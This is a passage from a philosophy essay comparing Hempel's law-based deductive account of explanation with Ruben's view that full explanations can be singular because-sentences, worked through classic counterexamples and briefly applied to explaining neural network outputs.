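# Are explanations arguments from laws or singular statements? Philosophical accounts and the explanation of model behaviour

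## What a theory of explanation has to settle

A theory of explanation sets out what it takes for one thing to explain another, and how an explanation differs from a merely accurate description. A bird guide, for example, may describe a species correctly in every detail without explaining why it looks or behaves as it does. Theories of explanation deal with why things happen or are as they are. They leave aside other uses of the word, such as explaining how to bake a pie, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Explanation* points out.

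Suppose that the snow on a lawn melts one Tuesday and someone asks why. One neighbour answers, "The snow melted because the weather turned warm." Another neighbour writes out a deduction:

- At ordinary air pressure, snow that reaches 0 °C and goes on taking in heat melts.
- On Tuesday the snow on the lawn reached 0 °C and went on taking in heat from the warm air.
- Therefore the snow on the lawn melted on Tuesday.

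The neighbours agree about the snow, the weather and the physics, but philosophers dispute which neighbour has given the explanation. Carl Hempel, the most influential writer on the subject in the last century, held that the deduction is the explanation and the because-sentence is a shortened, incomplete version of it. The philosopher David-Hillel Ruben replied that a sentence of this kind can be the whole explanation, so long as it describes the facts suitably.

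Hempel's view is called the deductive-nomological (D-N) account, "nomological" meaning roughly "having to do with laws". Hempel and Oppenheim introduced it in *Studies in the Logic of Explanation* (1948) with the example of a thermometer. When someone plunges a mercury thermometer into hot water, the column drops for a moment and then climbs. The glass warms first and expands, which leaves the mercury more room. Then the heat reaches the mercury, which expands more than glass does. One can deduce both the drop and the rise from the laws of thermal expansion and a description of the thermometer. Hempel restated the account at much greater length and answered its early critics in *Aspects of Scientific Explanation* (1965).

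Ruben replied in a book, *Explaining Explanation* (1990), later updated and expanded in a second edition (2012), and in an essay, *Singular Explanation and the Social Sciences* (1990). The essay starts from an old dispute about history and sociology. Some philosophers, whom Ruben calls difference theorists, hold that explanations in the social sciences differ in structure from those in the natural sciences. According to the essay, they believe that all full explanations in the natural sciences include laws, but that at least some in the social sciences do not. Hempel rejected the belief about the social sciences. Ruben challenges the general requirement behind the belief about the natural sciences, that full explanations must include laws, so his conclusion applies to physics as much as to history.

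### Sentences, arguments and what they explain

The *explanandum* is the thing that needs explaining, and the *explanans* is what explains it. In 1948 Hempel and Oppenheim used both terms for pieces of language. They defined the explanandum as the sentence that describes the phenomenon, and expressly excluded the phenomenon itself. By 1965 Hempel used the word for either one and let context show which he meant. The choice affects what form an explanation can take, because the conclusion of a deduction has to be a sentence, not a phenomenon such as melting snow.

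"Explanation" also has two uses. *Reasons Why Arguments And Explanations Are Different* (2014) separates the act of explaining from its product. The act takes place at a certain time, between certain people. The product is what the speaker puts forward, and two speakers on different days can put forward the same one. Hempel and Ruben disagree about the product, so everyday speech cannot decide between them by itself. People may say only "because the weather turned warm" because everyone present already knows that warmth melts snow, so the lack of a stated law doesn't show whether the product contains one.

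The argument theory is Hempel's view that full explanations are arguments, and the sentence theory is the view that they are typically single sentences, or several sentences joined by "and". An argument is a set of sentences made up of a conclusion and the premises that are supposed to support it. It is valid or invalid, and it is sound if it is valid and its premises are true, but it is not itself true or false, whereas a because-sentence is true or false as a whole. For "the snow melted because the weather turned warm" to be true, the snow must have melted, the weather must have turned warm, and the two must be connected in the right way.

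Arguments can also give someone grounds for a belief without explaining anything. Hempel distinguished two kinds of why-question. Someone who asks "Why did the television apparatus on Ranger VI fail?" presupposes that it failed and wants an explanation, while someone who responds "Why?" to a forecast that a hurricane will veer out into the Atlantic wants reasons to believe the forecast. A wet lawn on Tuesday evening is a good reason to believe that the snow has melted, but it doesn't explain the melting. Hempel nevertheless thought that any adequate explanation must also supply possible grounds for believing that the thing occurred. This requirement is one of the main reasons for treating explanations as arguments, since arguments supply grounds, so anyone who doubts it has less reason to accept the argument theory.

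### Single events and regularities

A *singular explanation* explains one particular fact or event. Ruben's examples are explanations of why Vesuvius erupted in 79 CE and why Protestantism arose in northern Europe in the sixteenth century. He contrasts these with a student who mixes two chemicals in a test tube and explains the result. The student may speak of "this mixture", but the particular test tube is of no interest. The explanation concerns a regularity, namely why chemicals of those two types react in that way. Grammar is therefore a poor guide to whether an explanation is singular, and Ruben admits that the line is not always easy to see. He restricts his claims to explanations that are singular in fact as well as in grammar.

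Hempel meant his account to cover both. He held that we explain a regularity by deducing it from a wider one, as when physicists derive Galileo's law of falling bodies from Newton's laws of motion and gravitation. Hempel concedes that this derivation is only approximate. Galileo's law makes the acceleration of a falling body constant, while Newton's theory implies that it grows very slightly as the body nears the ground, so the two strictly contradict each other. Newton's theory implies only that Galileo's law holds almost exactly over short falls. The argument theory is still at its most natural here, because one general statement is being explained by others. Ruben's restriction doesn't affect explanations of regularities, so the dispute is about particular cases such as Vesuvius and the snow.

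Hempel refused to treat the single case separately because anyone who can explain it from laws can also explain every case like it. Suppose a piece of ice floats in a beaker of water, and the water level stays the same as the ice melts. Archimedes' principle and the conservation of mass explain why: the ice displaces its own weight of water, and it melts into exactly that much water. These laws imply that the level will stay the same whenever ice floats in a glass of water at room temperature, and none of them is specific to this beaker. Ruben grants a weaker version of the point, that in some sense one always explains an event as an event of a certain kind. Whether the general statement belongs in the explanation is a separate question.

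### Full and partial explanations

A *full* explanation contains everything it needs, and a *partial* one leaves some of this out. The dispute depends largely on this distinction, because Hempel never denied that people explain things with short because-sentences. Hempel and Oppenheim discuss the remark that a car turned over "because" a tyre blew out at high speed. They class it as incomplete because it contains no law and does not describe the circumstances well enough for anyone to have predicted the accident from it. In some cases the gap is trivial, as when someone says that a lump of sugar disappeared because it went into hot tea. In others nobody knows how to fill it. Hempel and Oppenheim mention critics who trace the peculiarities of an artist's work to a type of neurosis, which may be a real clue but is far from enough to predict the work.

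Hempel later compared a causal statement of this sort, which leaves its conditions and laws unspecified, to a note recording that treasure is hidden somewhere. The note becomes more useful as it gives the location more precisely. A counterexample to his account therefore has to be a *full* explanation without a law, since he would reply that an ordinary explanation without one is only partial.

Philosophers disagree about how much a full explanation must contain. David Lewis required more than Hempel did. Ruben reads him as requiring the whole truth about the matter, to which nobody could add anything "without irrelevance or error". Ruben objects that no one could then give a full explanation of anything. The causal history of the snow's melting, for example, goes back through the week's weather to the formation of the sun and beyond. On Ruben's own view, the whole truth about an event contains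 many full explanations of it, and a speaker can give one without giving the rest.

Everyday judgements of whether an explanation is complete may also depend on what the audience already believes. Hempel's critic Michael Scriven gave this explanation as a complete one: William the Conqueror never invaded Scotland because he had no desire for the Scottish nobles' lands and had secured his northern border by defeating King Malcolm. *Explanation and Understanding in Social Science* (1991), a reply to Ruben, agrees that this could be complete in ordinary usage, but not if people knew William to be a quarrelsome megalomaniac who always wanted another war. They would then want to know why he had behaved so sensibly. If completeness in ordinary usage depends on the audience in this way, appealing to that usage gives weak support to Scriven's side, and arguably to Hempel's as well.

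### The orthodox view of laws

Hempel and Ruben both work with what Ruben calls the orthodox view of laws, on which a law of nature is at least a true universal generalisation of the form "all F are G". In logical notation this is ∀x(Fx → Gx), which means that anything that is F is also G. An example is "All gases expand when heated under constant pressure".

No orthodox theorist thinks that truth and generality are enough to make a statement a law. In Hempel's example, all the members of the Greenbury School Board for 1964 happen to be bald. This generalisation may be true, but it cannot explain why Harry Smith, a member, is bald, and it gives no reason to think that Robert Crocker would be bald if he joined. By contrast, the law that gases expand when heated under constant pressure does support the claim that the oxygen in a certain cylinder would have expanded if someone had heated it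 under constant pressure. Ruben adds that a conditional of this type counts as true whenever its "if" part is false. If nothing in the universe is F, then "all F are G" and "all F are not G" are both true, and both would be laws if truth and generality were enough.

Philosophers have tried to close the gap by requiring laws to hold with a special kind of necessity or to occupy a special place in science. Hempel admitted that he had no fully satisfactory criterion for what counts as a law, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, none proposed since has won general acceptance. This is awkward for an account that requires every explanation to include a law. Biologists rely on Mendel's law of segregation, according to which each of the two forms of a gene has an even chance of entering a sperm or egg cell, but the rule has known exceptions. If it is not a law, then either much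 of biology is not explanatory or explanations do not need laws.

Other critics reject the orthodox view as a whole. Fred Dretske and David Armstrong took laws to be relations between properties, and held that these relations underlie the generalisations. Ruben has some sympathy with such views but puts them aside, saying that his argument would have to run differently if one of them were right. Hicks (2020), in *Breaking the explanatory circle*, reports a related complaint against philosophers in the tradition of David Hume, who deny that one event can ever necessitate another. Several authors have argued that laws without such necessity behind them could not explain anything.

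### Where the accounts disagree

With this vocabulary, the disagreement over the snow divides into four questions. The first is whether an explanation is an argument or a sentence, and the second is whether it must contain a law. These two are easy to confuse, but a person can answer them separately. "The soap bubbles first expanded and then receded; therefore they first expanded" is a valid argument without a law, and Hempel denies that it explains the expansion. "The snow melted because the air was warm and all snow melts in warm air" is a single sentence that contains a general statement. Ruben rejects both of Hempel's requirements, though he accepts, as *Explanation and Understanding in Social Science* stresses, that explanations need laws in other ways.

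A theory of explanation must also settle what kinds of thing explain and are explained. The candidates include sentences, events and facts. The melting of the snow was one event, but there are many facts about it, and the reason the snow melted at all may differ from the reason it melted as slowly as it did. Hempel wrote that a request to explain the aurora borealis has a clear meaning only once we know which of its features are to be explained, for instance that the lights normally appear in high northern latitudes.

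Finally, a theory of explanation has to settle which facts about the world make an explanation true. For Hempel, calling the warm weather the cause of the melting implies that a regularity connects events of those kinds. His opponents may take the causal connection itself as basic. Causes might not be the whole answer either. In an example of Hempel's, a pendulum's length *l* explains its period *t* by the law *t* = 2π√(*l*/*g*), where *g* is the acceleration of free fall. The law gives a pendulum 100 centimetres long a period of about two seconds, but he thought that nobody would say the length *caused* the period.

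### A minimal account of a neural network

The same questions arise about trained neural networks. A neural network is a computer program that turns an input, such as a photograph or a piece of text, into an output through a very large number of simple calculations. In a typical network, each unit multiplies the numbers that reach it by stored numbers called *weights*, adds up the results and applies a fixed function to the sum. Training adjusts the weights, which then stay the same from one input to the next in ordinary use. The numbers that the units compute for a particular input are the *activations*, and the whole calculation from input to output is a *forward pass*. Someone who asks why a network labelled this photograph "wolf" wants a singular explanation, like the person who asks about Vesuvius, while someone who asks why it mislabels dogs in general is asking about a regularity.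 To answer either question, researchers often look for a *feature*, a pattern of activation that they pick out and usually label with a concept, such as "pointed ears". The label is the researchers' own description, so they need to test whether it is a good one. A common test is an *intervention*, in which the researcher sets one part of the network to a chosen value, for example by fixing an activation at zero, lets the rest of the forward pass run, and observes whether the output changes.

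## Explanation as derivation from laws, and the counterexamples

Hempel and Oppenheim set out the D-N account as a list of conditions on arguments. An argument explains a particular fact if it meets all of these:

- The explanandum sentence follows logically from the premises.
- At least one premise is a law, and without it the explanandum sentence would no longer follow.
- The premises have empirical content, so that observation or experiment can count for or against them.
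- The premises are true.

Hempel summed up the form of such an argument in a schema. Each C states a particular condition, each L is a law, and E is the explanandum sentence:

- C₁, C₂, …, Cₖ
- L₁, L₂, …, Lᵣ
- Therefore E

Hempel and Oppenheim noticed that the condition about empirical content is redundant, because premises without empirical content could not imply a sentence that has it, such as one about melting snow. The truth condition would rule out the abandoned phlogiston theory, but Hempel wanted to say that it had once offered an explanation of burning. He therefore called an argument of the right form a "potential" explanation whether or not its premises are true. In a 1964 postscript he added that truth is what makes an explanation correct, and that anyone analysing only the logical structure of explanations can ignore it.

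### A worked case

Someone puts two kilograms of copper at 60 °C into three kilograms of water at 20 °C. The copper and the water both reach 22.5 °C, then cool together to the temperature of the surrounding air. Ruben gives this case near the start of *Explaining Explanation* as an example of a typical scientific explanation. The explanation has to show why the two meet at 22.5 °C and not at, say, 40 °C, halfway between their starting temperatures.

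The answer depends on specific heat, the amount of heat that warms one kilogram of a substance by one degree. In units that give water a specific heat of 1, copper has a specific heat of 0.1. The particular conditions in the argument are the two masses and the two starting temperatures. The laws are the conservation of energy and the general statements that copper and water have these specific heats. Let T be the temperature at which the copper and the water meet. The copper cools by 60 − T degrees and the water warms by T − 20 degrees. Since energy is neither created nor destroyed, the heat that the copper loses equals the heat that the water gains:

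0.1 × 2 × (60 − T) = 1 × 3 × (T − 20)

This simplifies to 12 − 0.2T = 3T − 60, so 3.2T = 72 and T = 22.5. The arithmetic also shows why the result is so close to the water's starting temperature. Warming the water by one degree takes fifteen times as much heat as warming the copper by one degree, so the copper cools by 37.5 degrees while the water warms by only 2.5.

The argument is valid, and nothing about T would follow without the conservation of energy, but its premises may not all be true. The equation ignores any heat that escapes before the copper and the water reach the same temperature, and some must escape, since they go on cooling afterwards. A more careful argument would allow for the loss or conclude only that T is about 22.5 °C. Ruben points out that explanations of single events usually have to treat a system as closed when it isn't, and that outside the most abstract parts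 of science we can state very few laws without exceptions. If we apply the truth condition strictly, complete explanations are rare.

### Why the account appealed

Anyone who knew the masses, the starting temperatures and the laws could have predicted the temperature of 22.5 °C. For Hempel, an explanation lets us understand why something happened by showing that it was to be expected. The philosopher Wesley Salmon later called this "nomic expectability", meaning expectability based on laws.

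This idea also accounts for what people learn from an explanation when they already know every premise. John Stuart Mill held a similar view in the nineteenth century, and Ruben, discussing Mill, compares a deduction to the directions for a jigsaw puzzle, which supply no new pieces but show how the pieces fit together. Someone may know the temperatures and the conservation of energy and still be surprised by how they combine.

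The account also does without an unanalysed notion of cause. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Hempel and other empiricists regarded "cause", "law" and "explanation" as related and poorly understood concepts, and thought it circular to define one in terms of another. They could take deduction from logic, and they hoped to define a law as a regularity that meets further conditions acceptable to empiricists. This would let them translate causal claims into claims about regularities. For example, on Hempel's analysis, to say that a lighted cigarette caused a fire by falling on a haystack is to say that it fell in circumstances of a kind in which a fire always follows, even if nobody can list those circumstances in full.

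Explanations in some physical theories don't have to mention causes. An astronomer who explains an eclipse starts from the positions and momenta of the sun, the moon and the planets at some earlier time, allows for outside influences, and calculates where they will be later. Hempel thought that this earlier state of the whole system replaces the everyday notion of a cause. Similarly, it would be hard to pick out one event that caused the copper and water to reach a final temperature of exactly 22.5 °C.

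### Laws that give only probabilities

Many laws state only how probable something is, so nothing certain follows from them about a single case. Hempel added another model for these, the *inductive-statistical* (I-S) model. The simplest statistical laws have the form p(G, F) = r, which means that in the long run a proportion r of the cases of F are also cases of G. In Ruben's report of Hempel's main example, a patient with a streptococcus infection takes penicillin and recovers:

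- The probability that a person with a streptococcus infection recovers after taking penicillin is close to 1.
- This patient had a streptococcus infection and took penicillin.
- Therefore, very probably, this patient recovered.

The premises support the conclusion without guaranteeing it. Hempel required them to make it highly probable, though he never gave a figure. This requirement has odd results for chance events. Half the atoms in a large sample of radon decay within 3.82 days. Given this law, it is nearly certain that about half the sample will decay in that time, but a particular atom is as likely to survive as to decay. On Hempel's model, then, the law helps explain why about half the sample decayed but not why a particular atom did.

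Two inductive arguments with true premises can also support opposite conclusions, a weakness that deductive arguments lack. If a conclusion follows deductively from some premises, it still follows when someone adds another true premise. But suppose the patient is over eighty and has a weak heart, and that very few such patients recover. An inductive argument that includes these facts makes it very probable that the patient will not recover, although the premises of the earlier argument are still true.

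Hempel therefore required an I-S explanation to use all the available information relevant to the outcome. This requirement rules out the simpler argument once the doctor knows about the patient's age and heart, but it makes an I-S explanation depend on what people know. Ruben, following the philosopher Alberto Coffa, objects to this dependence. If strict laws determine everything that happens, an I-S argument is only an incomplete D-N explanation. If some things really are a matter of chance, a complete I-S explanation should rest on the actual chances, whether or not anyone has discovered them.

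### Explanation and prediction

On both models an explanation gives grounds for expecting something, which makes explanation look much like prediction. Hempel's example is Evangelista Torricelli's explanation of why a pump cannot raise water more than about 34 feet. Torricelli proposed that the weight of the air pushes the water up the pipe and can support a column only that high. Mercury is about fourteen times as heavy as water, so the air should support only 34/14 feet of it, a little under two and a half feet. Torricelli tested this with mercury and got that result. The laws that explained a familiar fact about pumps had also predicted a new one about mercury.

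Hempel and Oppenheim concluded that explanations and predictions have the same structure and differ in whether people already know that the event has occurred. Their thesis is that every adequate explanation could have served as a prediction, and that every adequate prediction could serve as an explanation.

Hempel never gave up the claim that explanations are potential predictions. The claim is trivially true of D-N explanations, since their conclusions follow from their premises. Michael Scriven's counterexample was paresis, a disease that only syphilis causes. Few people with syphilis develop paresis, so nobody could have predicted a patient's paresis from the syphilis, but the syphilis still seems to explain it. Hempel replied that buying a ticket is likewise necessary for winning the Irish sweepstakes, but doesn't explain why a man won.

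Hempel dealt with a similar case by supplying a missing premise. Strong ultraviolet light gives only some people skin cancer. If a woman develops cancer after exposure, her doctor can infer that she was sensitive to the light, and her sensitivity and the exposure together explain the cancer. The doctor could not have predicted it, because the cancer is the only evidence that she was sensitive. This is consistent with Hempel's view, which requires only that someone who had known all the premises in time could have made the prediction. The explanation is not circular either, because the cancer is evidence for a premise, not a premise itself. The same approach would work for paresis if some hidden factor separates the patients who develop it from those who don't. If the difference were pure chance, Hempel would have to say that nothing explains why a particular patient developed the disease.

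The claim that every adequate prediction could serve as an explanation is harder to defend. Koplik spots are small whitish spots that appear inside the cheeks early in measles. A doctor who sees them can predict that a child will soon have a high fever, but the spots do not explain the fever. Hempel suggested that people may hesitate to call this an explanation because they doubt it is a law that fever follows the spots. A small local dose of the virus might produce the spots without a full case of measles, which would make them a reliable but not infallible sign. He left open whether the claim is true.

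Ruben rejects this reply. If measles nearly always follows the spots, the I-S model implies that the spots explain the measles, but they don't. Even someone who was certain that measles always follows the spots would not think that the spots explained it.

### Short explanations as incomplete arguments

Hempel classed everyday because-sentences as either arguments with unstated premises or mere sketches of arguments. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes two readings of this view. On the first, "the snow melted because the weather turned warm" is implicitly a D-N argument, and its unstated premises are part of what the speaker claims. On the second, the D-N argument is an ideal, and the sentence explains the melting to the extent that it conveys part of that argument's content.

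Either way, it is hard to see how the hidden argument could help people understand the melting. Many people who give and accept such explanations have no concept of a law of nature or a valid argument, and they should be able to grasp whatever makes a sentence enlightening to them. It is also unclear which argument is the hidden one. Someone might derive the melting from laws about ice and heat, from laws about molecules, or from quantum mechanics, and the short sentence does not seem to be about all three.

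Ruben also complains that everyday examples cannot refute Hempel's view, because on that view it could turn out that nobody has ever given a complete explanation. But this defence doesn't work against a complete argument that meets all of Hempel's conditions and still fails to explain its conclusion. Most of the well-known counterexamples are arguments of this kind. They show that deriving a fact from true laws and conditions is not enough to explain it, though they don't show that explanations can do without laws.

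### Irrelevant premises

Salmon's best-known example concerns a man who takes his wife's birth control pills:

- Every man who regularly takes birth control pills avoids pregnancy.
- John Jones is a man who has regularly taken birth control pills.
- Therefore John Jones has avoided pregnancy.

The argument is valid, its premises are true, and the conclusion does not follow without the general premise. Yet the pills have nothing to do with why Jones isn't pregnant. The general premise has no exceptions, and it supports the claim that any other man who took the pills would avoid pregnancy too. Hempel could deny that it is a law, but as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes, that denial needs a principled reason, and Hempel had no full criterion for laws that would supply one.

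The same thing happens when someone drops a lump of sugar into water that a priest has blessed:

- All sugar dissolves when someone puts it into holy water.
- Someone put this lump of sugar into holy water.
- Therefore this lump of sugar dissolved.

A defender of Hempel might say that these are still explanations, though poor ones. Holy water is water and a man who takes the pills is a man, so each argument contains the relevant information. Ruben replies that the irrelevant addition destroys the explanation. That Jones is a man explains why he isn't pregnant, but that he is a man who takes birth control pills does not. Some readers may be more willing to accept the explanation in the sugar example. Even so, a defender who argues this way concedes that only part of the premises is explanatory, and Hempel's conditions don't distinguish that part from the rest.

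The argument theory looked most natural for regularities, but irrelevant premises cause the same trouble there. Ruben takes this example from Ardon Lyon:

- All metals conduct electricity.
- Whatever conducts electricity is subject to gravity.
- Therefore all metals are subject to gravity.

Wood and glass are subject to gravity as well, so conducting electricity does not explain why metals are.

### Statistical relevance as a repair

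An obvious remedy is to admit only premises that make a difference to the outcome. Salmon developed this idea into the *statistical-relevance* model in the early 1970s. Within a group A, a property C is statistically relevant to an outcome B if the probability of B among the members of A that have C differs from its probability in A as a whole. In symbols, P(B | A and C) ≠ P(B | A). The model correctly counts the pills as irrelevant among men, whose probability of pregnancy is zero with or without them, and as relevant among women.

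A complete explanation on Salmon's model divides the group into classes with different probabilities of the outcome, gives the probability for each class, and says which class the individual belongs to. The division must continue until no further property would change the probabilities, and no two classes may have the same probability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with streptococcus patients, some of whom have a strain that penicillin cannot kill. Suppose patients who take penicillin for an ordinary strain are more likely to recover quickly than the other patients, who all have the same chance. The model then has two classes, and the second includes both patients who went without penicillin and those who took it against a resistant strain. The result is a table of probabilities, not an argument, so Salmon had already given up Hempel's claim that explanations are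 arguments.

The rule against classes with equal probabilities excludes too much. Ruben takes the following case from John Meixner, with a sample of salt that someone has put into water:

- All salt dissolves in water.
- This sample is salt.
- Therefore this sample dissolves in water.

"Because it was salt" is a shallow explanation of why a sample dissolved, but it does seem to be one. Baking soda and potassium chloride dissolve just as surely, so Salmon's rule puts them in the same class as salt. Within that class, whether a sample is salt makes no difference to whether it dissolves, just as whether water is holy makes no difference to whether it dissolves sugar. So if irrelevant detail disqualifies an explanation, it disqualifies "because it was salt" too.

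Two candidate explanations would remain. One is that the sample was salt or baking soda or potassium chloride or any of the other substances that are equally certain to dissolve. The other is that it had a certain molecular structure that all these substances share. Ruben rejects both. Nobody has to list the other soluble substances to explain why salt dissolved. The molecular explanation is deeper, but it doesn't cancel the shallower one, that the sample was salt, which people could give before they knew anything about salt's structure. Counting only the deepest explanation, as a defender of Salmon might, would also disqualify much of what passes for explanation in science. For example, the fact that the metal was copper would no longer help explain the final temperature of 22.5 °C, because any metal with a specific heat of 0.1 would have given the same result.

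### The arsenic and the bus

Ruben adapts another counterexample from Peter Achinstein. Jones eats a pound of arsenic, and soon afterwards a bus runs him over and kills him. Assume that this much arsenic always kills within a day:

- Anyone who eats at least a pound of arsenic dies within 24 hours.
- Jones ate at least a pound of arsenic.
- Therefore Jones died within 24 hours.

Every premise is true and the conclusion follows, but Jones died because of the bus. The arsenic is a *pre-empted cause*, something that would have produced the effect if another cause had not produced it first. Unlike the birth control pills, arsenic is the kind of thing that can explain a death, and the same argument would have been a good explanation if the bus had missed him.

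Adding a *ceteris paribus* ("other things being equal") clause to the law would exclude the counterexample, but Hempel's conditions provide no reason to add one, because the law is true as it stands. With the clause, the argument would need a premise that other things were equal. The bus makes that premise false, so the argument would no longer meet the truth condition. However, the purpose of such a clause is to protect a law from apparent exceptions, such as someone who ate a pound of arsenic and survived because a doctor acted quickly. Jones is not even an apparent exception, since he ate the arsenic and died within 24 hours, just as the law implies.

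The clause does matter if the law mentions causing: "If anyone eats at least a pound of arsenic, then, other things being equal, eating it causes that person's death within 24 hours." Without the clause, Jones would be an exception to this law, because the arsenic did not cause his death. The clause makes the argument fail, as it should, because other things were not equal. Ruben objects that Hempel cannot use such a law, because on the orthodox view a causal law is a generalisation about what accompanies or follows what and does not contain the word "causes".

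Ruben also objects that, even when arsenic does kill someone, the new law would explain why the arsenic caused the death, not why the person died. That the arsenic caused the death implies that the person died, but on Hempel's account an argument that explains a sentence need not explain everything the sentence implies. For example, "Jones died" implies "Jones ate arsenic or Jones died", but this longer sentence already follows from the premise that Jones ate arsenic, so the law is no longer essential. This objection seems weaker than the one about the word "causes". "Jones died within 24 hours" does not follow from the particular premises alone, so the law remains essential to deriving it, and an argument with that conclusion could meet Hempel's conditions. However, the repair puts an unanalysed notion of cause into the laws.

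Another defence, making the explanandum more exact, does not remove the counterexample. No law about arsenic implies that Jones died of crushed ribs at ten past three, so the arsenic argument cannot explain that fact. But Hempel allowed any fact that a sentence can describe to be an explanandum, including the fact that Jones died within 24 hours, and the arsenic argument still meets every condition for explaining that.

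Statistical relevance does not help here either. Ruben supposes that eating the arsenic and being hit by the bus each give a 0.98 probability of death. Salmon's rule would then put the two in the same class, and the explanation would be that something happened to Jones that had a 0.98 probability of killing him. We would want to know which of the two killed him, and this explanation leaves that out.

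The case is also a stronger objection to the link between prediction and explanation than the Koplik spots are. Someone who knew only about the arsenic could have correctly predicted Jones's death on excellent grounds. Hempel cannot attribute our reluctance to say that the arsenic explains the death to doubts about the law, since everyone accepts the same law in explaining deaths that arsenic did cause.

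### The flagpole and its shadow

In Sylvain Bromberger's example, a flagpole stands upright on level ground in sunlight:

- Light travels in straight lines.
- The flagpole is 10 metres high and the sun is 26.6° above the horizon.
- Therefore the flagpole's shadow is 20 metres long.

The calculation uses the formula *s* = *h* / tan θ, where *s* is the length of the shadow, *h* is the height of the pole and θ is the angle of the sun. The tangent of 26.6° is almost exactly one half, so the shadow is twice as long as the pole is high. This is a good explanation of the shadow's length. But the formula works equally well in reverse:

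- Light travels in straight lines.
- The flagpole's shadow is 20 metres long and the sun is 26.6° above the horizon.
- Therefore the flagpole is 10 metres high.

A surveyor could use this argument to find out how high the pole is, but it doesn't explain why the pole is that high. One could also derive the angle of the sun from the pole and the shadow, but that doesn't explain the sun's position either. The same problem arises whenever a law is an equation or has the form "this happens if and only if that happens". For example, given that the copper and the water ended up at 22.5 °C, the calorimetry equation implies that the copper started at 60 °C, but the final temperature does not explain the starting temperature.

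Statistical relevance cannot establish that the pole's height explains the shadow's length and not the reverse, because relevance is symmetric. If the height of the pole changes the probability of a 20-metre shadow, then the length of the shadow changes the probability of a 10-metre pole.

Hempel's boldest response to such cases was to doubt that they are counterexamples. The pendulum law, for instance, lets us calculate a pendulum's period from its length and its length from its period. Hempel agreed that people are much readier to say that the length explains the period. He suggested that this is because they think we can change the length at will and thereby control the period, but not the reverse. He found this reason questionable, since we can also change the period at will, by changing the length. He concluded that common sense offers no clear way to decide which derivations of this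 kind are explanations.

The reply seems to concede the point at issue. If the way to change the period is to change the length, then length and period are not on a par, because nobody changes the length by first changing the period. Ruben adds that if common sense cannot decide the matter, neither can Hempel's own conditions, since both derivations meet them.

Hempel even allowed a later event to help explain an earlier one. According to Fermat's principle of least time, light that travels from a point in air to a point in water takes the quickest available path. Given that a beam reached the point in the water, one can derive from this principle that it had earlier passed through a certain point. Hempel thought that people resist calling this an explanation because they expect an explanation to show how earlier events brought the thing about. He replied that it is unclear what "bringing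 about" means, and that he saw no reason to reject every explanation that refers to later events.

This position is consistent, and Fermat's principle is a respectable part of physics, so the example is not absurd. Accepting the reversed flagpole argument would be harder to defend, because Hempel would have to say that the pole's height and the shadow's length explain each other. Achinstein and James Woodward have argued that two facts can sometimes do this, and Ruben allows for it, but nobody thinks that a flagpole and its shadow are such a case.

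Salmon came to think that all these arguments fail to explain because they cite something that did not cause the outcome. The height of the pole causes the length of the shadow and not the reverse, the pills do not cause Jones to avoid pregnancy, and the bus, not the arsenic, caused the other Jones's death. Hempel could accept this diagnosis only if regularities were enough to distinguish causes from everything else, and in these cases they aren't. The regularity about poles and shadows holds in both directions, and the one about arsenic holds even when a bus causes the death. Requiring a premise that states what caused what would exclude all the bad arguments, but it would rely on an unanalysed notion of causation, which Hempel had set out to avoid.

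## Why adding a cause leads from arguments to singular sentences

To put the missing cause into a D-N argument, one can either require a premise that describes the event that was in fact the cause, or add a premise stating that this event was the cause. The first option keeps most of Hempel's account. Ruben's main argument for the sentence theory is that the first option does not work and the second makes the rest of the D-N argument unnecessary.

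### Requiring a premise about the cause

The first repair goes back to Aristotle. One can infer that the planets are near because they don't twinkle, or that they don't twinkle because they are near, but Aristotle held that only the second inference is explanatory, since nearness is the cause. Brody (1972), in *Towards an Aristotelean Theory of Scientific Explanation*, argued that Aristotle had already seen and solved the difficulties in Hempel's account, partly with a notion of cause that involves more than regular succession. In its simplest version, the repair requires an explanation to be an argument that meets all of Hempel's conditions and also has an essential premise describing the cause.

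Requiring an argument to mention a cause of what it derives handles the flagpole and arsenic cases. The derivation of the shadow's length mentions a cause of that length, so it passes. The reverse derivation and the arsenic argument mention no cause of what they derive, so they fail. An argument that mentioned the bus and used a law about people hit by buses at that speed would pass.

In the holy water example, dropping the sugar into the water and dropping it into the holy water are the same event. That event caused the sugar to dissolve, so a premise about holy water does describe the cause. Ruben replies that causes are events but explanations cite facts, and the fact that the sugar was in holy water includes the blessing, which made no difference. The repair must therefore require the premise to describe the cause by the features that mattered.

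### McCarthy's derivations

McCarthy (1977), in *On an Aristotelian Model of Scientific Explanation*, showed that the repaired account still admits arguments that explain nothing. His simplest recipe works for any event that has a cause. Applied to the snow on the lawn, it gives:

- All copper conducts electricity.
- The weather turned warm, and this wire is copper.
- Either this wire does not conduct electricity, or the weather did not turn warm, or the snow melted.
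- Therefore the snow melted.

In symbols, the premises are ∀x(Ax → Bx), C ∧ Ao and ¬Bo ∨ ¬C ∨ D, and the conclusion is D. Since the wire is copper, the law implies that it conducts electricity, which rules out the first option in the third premise. The warm weather rules out the second, so the snow melted. The argument is valid and its premises are true. It would be invalid without the law, and it mentions the real cause of the melting, but copper has nothing to do with the snow.

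The third premise looks like a trick because it follows from the conclusion. An "either … or" statement is true if any of its parts is true. Jaegwon Kim had already proposed a rule against such premises in 1963. Roughly, if we break the particular premises down into their simplest "either … or" components, no component may follow from the explanandum. The rule excludes the argument about copper.

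McCarthy's second derivation satisfies the rule. Someone dips a white peg in black paint, and the peg turns black. Henry is a crow, and we assume it is a law that all crows are black.

1. All crows are black.
2. Whatever turns the colour of a black thing turns black.
3. Someone dipped the peg in black paint, and Henry is a crow.
4. Either nobody dipped the peg in black paint, or the peg turned the colour of Henry.
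5. Therefore the peg turned black.

Lines 1 and 3 imply that Henry is black. Line 3 also rules out the first half of line 4, so the peg turned the colour of Henry. Line 2 then implies that the peg turned black, so the argument is valid. Its premises are also true. Line 4 is true because the peg did end up the same colour as Henry.

The argument also needs both the law and the cause. Without line 1, the premises would allow Henry to be white, in which case the peg would have turned white. Without the dipping, line 4 could be true because of its first half alone, and nothing would follow about the peg's colour. The conclusion does not imply line 4 either, because a peg that turns black has turned the colour of Henry only if Henry is black.

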